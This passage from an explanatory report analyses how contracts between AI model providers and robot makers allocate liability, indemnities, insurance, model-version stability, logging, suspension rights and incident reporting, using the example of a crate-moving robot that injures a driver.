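| Google, Gemini API | 6 months' fees | None | Arising from misuse, a breach of the terms, or content sent through the API |

### How much of the million comes back

Suppose the integrator has paid the driver 1 million euros and spends 40,000 euros a year on the API. Without a cap, a court might let it recover 300,000 euros from the provider, as in the earlier example of recourse. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the most it can recover is

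40,000 / 1,000,000 = 4%

Google's cap of six months' fees lowers the maximum to 20,000 euros, or 2%. Google may also choose to supply the API again instead of paying. Customers who buy through Google Cloud get a cap of twelve months' fees, but Google Cloud also applies separate pre-release terms to previews such as ER 2. The integrator should check those terms for a lower limit.

The cap depends on what the integrator has spent, not on how badly someone is hurt. If the crate falls two months after the integrator's first payment, a cap equal to the past twelve months' fees is about 6,700 euros, or 0.7% of the loss. New products therefore get the least protection, at a time when nobody has found their faults yet.

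Even 4% is optimistic, because all three companies exclude liability for indirect or consequential losses. An arbitrator might count the payment to the driver as such a loss, leaving the integrator with nothing.

The integrator's best argument is that the OpenAI and Google caps don't cover a right of recourse, because that right comes from national law. OpenAI limits liability "under the Agreement", and Google limits it for claims "under the Terms", whereas Anthropic expressly applies its cap to negligence and strict product liability. Relying on this argument would be financially risky for an integrator, since the caps are plainly meant to be broad.

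### Indemnities for copyright but not injury

Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims, such as one that a model's output infringes someone's copyright. Neither company would have to cover the driver's claim, even though a salesperson may truthfully tell an integrator that the provider indemnifies its customers.

A device maker may not get much from the copyright indemnity either. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that a customer uses with other companies' products, and a robot arm is presumably such a product. Anthropic has a similar exclusion. Google lists the cloud services its indemnity covers, and the list includes only generally available versions of Gemini. ER 2 is a preview, so it probably doesn't qualify.

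The indemnities the integrator gives are more worrying, because the caps don't apply to them. Anthropic requires customers to cover claims "related to" their inputs. The photograph of the shelf is an input, so if Anthropic supplied the planner and the driver sued Anthropic over it, Anthropic could ask the integrator to pay the whole judgment. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the integrator must cover claims related to its "Customer Applications", and a robot that runs on the model would probably count as one. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's 2026 version still excludes indemnities from the cap.

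Which company the driver sues first could therefore decide who bears the loss. If the provider pays first, it may recover everything, but an integrator in the same position recovers at most 4%.

The integrator has some defenses. Anthropic's indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract. California courts generally don't read an indemnity as covering the indemnified company's own active negligence unless the clause makes this clear. But an integrator shouldn't have to win a second case to avoid paying for a defect in the provider's planner, so the indemnity is the first clause it should try to change.

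### When a court would set the cap aside

The Product Liability Directive protects the driver from contractual limits on liability but leaves contracts between companies to national law. European countries differ a good deal:

- **Ireland.** Courts generally enforce a clear cap between businesses, though not to protect a company from its own fraud.
- **Germany.** Courts review standard terms even between businesses. A cap that also covers gross negligence or bodily injury is normally void, and the whole clause falls away, so the provider's liability becomes unlimited.
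- **France.** A company can't rely on a cap if it acted deliberately or with gross fault. Courts also disregard a clause that deprives the contract's essential obligation of its substance.

A German integrator would have difficulty relying on the German rules to avoid the cap. Anthropic contracts with European customers through its Irish company and under Irish law, and businesses are largely free to choose the law of their contract.

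In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that the AI Act make unfair terms non-binding when suppliers impose them on small companies and start-ups. The final Act omits this rule and only lets the Commission's AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers.

In the United States, how far a contract can limit liability depends on state law. Anthropic and Google both choose California law for American customers. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code bars contracts that exempt a company from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that the section bars caps on damages for willful injury as well as complete exclusions. A cap on liability for ordinary negligence is normally enforceable between businesses.

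So if the provider was merely careless in testing its planner, the cap will probably still apply. If five integrators had reported overhanging crates and the provider hid the problem from a sixth, the sixth has a serious argument that the cap doesn't apply. This gives the provider another reason not to look for faults that nobody has reported to it.

An integrator may never get a court ruling on these clauses, because Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration. The driver's lawsuit could also end with a finding that the planner was defective, and an arbitrator who isn't bound by that finding could then decide the opposite. A negotiated agreement can prevent conflicting findings by letting either company bring the other into the driver's case.

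### Insurance

If the contract leaves 96% of the loss with the integrator, the integrator depends more on its insurer than on the provider to cover that loss. General liability policies have traditionally covered bodily injury, but since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. Verisk, a company that writes policy forms for the industry, drafted these exclusions. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation.

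The exclusions are optional, so two robot makers may have very different coverage. Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a trained model that can create content or responses. A planner that responds to a photograph with text commands seems to fit this definition, but it is less clear whether a model that outputs only motor movements does.

Technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover financial losses from faulty software or advice, often exclude bodily injury. An integrator could therefore hold both kinds of policy and still have no cover for the crate. Insurers including Munich Re and some in the Lloyd's market sell specialist AI insurance, but much of it is designed for financial losses from poor model performance.

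The integrator should ask its insurer for written confirmation that the policy covers bodily injury caused by a robot that uses another company's AI model. It should also ask whether it must report a change of model, because an insurer that priced the risk of one model may dispute a claim if the robot was using a different one at the time of the accident.

An uninsured integrator may be unable to reimburse a provider that had to pay the driver, so a provider that supplies robot makers should require them to carry product liability insurance and show proof of it each year.

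### What a stronger customer can get

The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026 for government buyers shows how much the terms can change. OpenAI drops the customer's indemnity and lifts the liability cap for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. It also gives up the right to suspend the service just because the customer broke a policy, and it refunds unused fees if it discontinues a service.

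A robot maker can't expect all of this. Federal agencies generally can't legally agree to open-ended indemnities, so OpenAI had little choice about that term. But the injury exception is a useful precedent because an integrator can point to wording that OpenAI has already accepted. The integrator should attach the exception to both the limit on the amount and the limit on indirect losses, to avoid a dispute over which one it lifts.

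Close partnerships between robot makers and AI laboratories presumably have better terms too, but the public knows little about them. Google DeepMind announced in January 2026 that it would work with Boston Dynamics on models for the Atlas humanoid. Google has also invested in Apptronik, which gives it a financial reason to keep Apptronik's robots safe. The companies haven't published who pays for an injury, how long a model version stays available or who can stop a deployment. Close partnerships can also end, as when the robot maker Figure left its collaboration with OpenAI in February 2025, about a year after announcing it, and moved to its own models.

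There is a reasonable case for liability caps. Take the earlier estimate of 0.6 injuries per million robot hours, and suppose the integrator's fee of 40,000 euros a year covers 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours. The robots would cause an average of 0.24 injuries a year, at an expected annual cost of 240,000 euros. If the provider bore 30% of that, it would owe an average of 72,000 euros a year to a customer that pays it 40,000, which no provider would accept at its normal price.

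The companies have several ways to divide the risk:

- **Remove the integrator's indemnity for defects in the planner.** This costs the provider least, because it only stops the provider from passing on losses that its own product caused. Every integrator should ask for it.
- **Set a separate cap for injuries**, such as 1 million euros. This suits a provider that can insure the amount and an integrator that pays enough to justify the premium.
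- **Share each loss according to fault, without a cap.** This gives both companies the best reasons to prevent accidents, but it is realistic only for partners of similar size.
- **Keep the cap and lower the price.** This can be sensible if the integrator spends the savings on insurance and an overhang sensor.

### Permitted use, information and testing

The integrator can rely on the provider's published policy or get written permission for its particular device. The published policy costs nothing and is good enough for a desk toy for adults. Written permission is better for the crate robot because a warehouse may use the same robot for ten years, while Anthropic can generally change its terms 30 days after posting the new version.

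A narrow permission, such as permission to move crates of up to 20 kilograms indoors, is easier to obtain, but a broad one saves the integrator from asking again for every new product. Either kind should state the conditions that make the use acceptable, so the integrator's engineers know what they have to build.

The choice of document for the permission also matters. If OpenAI's service terms conflict with a customer's agreement, the service terms prevail, and OpenAI can update them. In the government version, the order form takes precedence over every other document. An integrator should therefore put its permission in the order form and state that later policies can't override it.

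The provider can supply safety information either on request or in a fixed package with every model version. Answering requests suits a provider with thousands of small customers. A fixed package is better for robots because the integrator needs the same information each time: error rates on agreed tasks, the slowest response times and known failure modes. The AI Act already requires a written agreement on assistance for some high-risk systems. The package could be an annex to that agreement, as could a task list modeled on the car industry's development interface agreement.

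The integrator also needs clear permission to run safety tests. This is essential if it plans to test the robot with hostile instructions, because OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing. A provider may prefer to run the tests itself to protect its secrets, but it can't test how the finished robot behaves while holding a crate.

### Model versions and re-testing

An integrator can use the latest version of a model, stay on one version for an agreed period, or run a local copy that the provider can't change. The latest version gets security fixes quickly and suits products whose mistakes are harmless. Staying on one version is better for the crate robot, because the tests then apply to the model the robot uses. A local copy is the most stable, but few providers will hand over their best models, and the integrator has to install every fix itself.

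The standard terms give little protection here. Google may discontinue an API at any time and for any reason without liability. OpenAI's 2026 terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, give a customer five business days after notice of a material reduction in the service to decide whether to end the agreement. A change that makes a planner leave more crates over the edge removes none of its functions, so it might not trigger a notice. If it did, ten robots would need more than six shifts to complete the 30,000 test placements discussed earlier, so at one shift a day the deadline would pass before they finished.

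The notice a provider gives before retiring a model version should be based on how long the integrator needs to switch to a new one. Suppose testing takes two weeks, correcting the robot's software six, repeating the tests two and installing the change at every site four. That adds up to 14 weeks without delays, so one month's notice is too short and six months is a reasonable request. A provider may object that old versions occupy expensive computers and may have known flaws. The agreement can address this with a fee for extended support and an exception for urgent security fixes.

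Somebody also has to repeat the tests after an update. The provider could test each new version on a set of the integrator's shelf scenes before release, which would catch obvious faults before they reached any warehouse. But the provider might tune the model to those scenes, even unintentionally, so the integrator should keep some scenes private and run those tests itself. It can then install the new version at one site for a few weeks before the others, unless the old version has a fault so dangerous that waiting would be riskier than updating every site at once.

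### Logs and the right to switch off the model

After an accident, both companies need to know which picture the robot sent, which model version replied and what the robot did. The provider may not keep its records long enough. For paid use, Google keeps prompts and responses for a limited time, solely to detect policy violations and meet legal duties. OpenAI's 2025 agreement calls for deleting customer content within 30 days of the agreement's end, with some exceptions. An integrator that cancels its contract after an accident could therefore trigger the deletion of evidence it needs.

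The integrator can record everything or only unusual events. Recording everything takes little storage for a robot like this one. At one megabyte per placement, 480 placements take up about half a gigabyte per shift, or 240 gigabytes for 500 shifts a year. Recording only unusual events is better for a home robot, whose pictures show people's private lives, but the software that selects the events may classify a badly placed crate as normal and not record it. The agreement should also require the provider to preserve its own records after an accident and keep the model version available, so that an expert can test how often it makes the same mistake.

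The suspension terms need to balance the provider's need to stop a dangerous product quickly, as OpenAI did with FoloToy's bear, against a robot maker's need for time to take its machines out of service. Anthropic can suspend access if it suspects a policy violation or if serving the customer would make the service materially more expensive to provide, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. The agreement could allow immediate suspension for an attack or a danger to people, and require notice and a chance to fix the problem in other cases.

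The integrator also needs a right to stop using the model. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer generally can't cancel a minimum spending commitment, so an integrator that takes its robots out of service because a new planner is unsafe might still have to pay for the planner. That gives the integrator a financial reason to keep the robots running. The agreement between provider and integrator should suspend the commitment while the companies investigate.

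No contract can replace the robot's own ability to hold or set down its crate when the model is cut off. The integrator can also ask for a warning signal before a planned cutoff, or for limited service until each robot finishes its current job. A warning is enough for a robot that can park itself, but limited service is better for one that would block a fire exit if it stopped where it was, unless the model is the danger. If customers can't go weeks without the robots, the integrator needs a second planner and has to test it as thoroughly as the first.

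Clauses like these can fail long before anyone is hurt:

| Clause | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | The integrator's advertising shows a job that the permission doesn't cover |
| Information and test access | The provider answers technical questions with links to public web pages |
| Fixed versions and notice | The same test scenes get different answers under the same version name |
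| Re-testing | A new version reaches every site on the day of its release |
| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct a placement from last month |
| Incident notice | A large fleet runs for a year without reporting one near miss |
| Right to suspend | The emergency contact is a general support form |
| Safe state | Managers keep postponing the test in which someone unplugs the network cable |

### Who has to report what after the sale

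Several laws require companies to report problems with products they have sold. The deadlines are short, and the company that must report a problem often isn't the one that notices it.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Device's manufacturer | A vulnerability that attackers are using, or a severe security incident | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 |
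| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer of a consumer product | An accident that causes death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's legal provider | A serious incident linked to the system | Usually 15 days at most, 10 after a death |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
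| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, including to connected devices sold earlier. They wouldn't cover the crate accident if the planner made a mistake, but they might if it had followed an instruction somebody printed on a crate's label. In that case, the integrator would have 24 hours from learning of the attack to warn the authorities, and only the provider could tell it whether the same attack worked on other robots.

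The General Product Safety Regulation and section 15(b) cover consumer products, so they apply to toys and home robots but not to a robot sold only to warehouses. In the United States, a company that isn't sure whether it has to report can investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. A toymaker could easily spend all ten days waiting for the provider to explain why a toy bear gave a child dangerous advice.

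The reporting duty for high-risk AI won't apply until the postponed rules do, in December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, however, have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. If the planner is one of these models, a serious injury to the driver could count as such an incident, but the provider will learn of it only from the integrator or the press.

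Under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator of the crate robot must tell the authorities if it has reason to believe its robots are dangerous. In the United States, the driver's employer may be the first to report, since it generally has 24 hours to tell the workplace safety regulator that an employee has been admitted to hospital. Neither report automatically reaches the model provider or the other companies that use the same planner.

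### Sending information in both directions

Integrators hear about accidents, and providers can compare reports from many integrators. Suppose five robot makers each average one fallen crate per quarter, and a new planner version raises this to three. If falls happen at random, a robot maker whose average was still one would see three or more in about 8% of quarters, so each company could reasonably attribute the increase to bad luck. The provider would see 15 falls where it expected five, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,400 quarters. It could recognize the fault quickly, but only if all five companies reported their falls.

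The agreement should require the integrator to report injuries within a day and near misses at least every month, in a fixed format that includes the model version. The provider should have to warn every affected integrator within a day of finding a dangerous pattern. Reporting only injuries would take less work, but a crate that a warehouse robot drops into an empty aisle reveals as much about the model's planning as one that hits somebody. The integrator needs a similar clause in its contract with the warehouse, whose staff may otherwise put the crate back without reporting the incident.

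Lawyers on both sides may resist sharing fault reports. A report is evidence of what the integrator knew, and it gives the provider knowledge that could later defeat its liability cap or support a negligence claim. The companies can agree that a report is not an admission of fault, but they can't stop a court from asking for it. Without reports, each company would learn about the same fault only after a separate injury.

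Standard confidentiality clauses can also restrict safety warnings. Anthropic treats a customer's inputs and outputs as that customer's confidential information, so a warning to other robot makers must not reveal them. An integrator that learns of a failure mode in confidence may tell its employees, agents and advisers, but not a warehouse that uses its robots, unless the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires permission for any public statement about the companies' relationship, which could delay a voluntary recall notice that names the model. The provider and integrator's agreement should let either company pass safety information to operators, authorities, insurers and other affected integrators without asking the other first, as long as it removes personal data and trade secrets that the recipients don't need.
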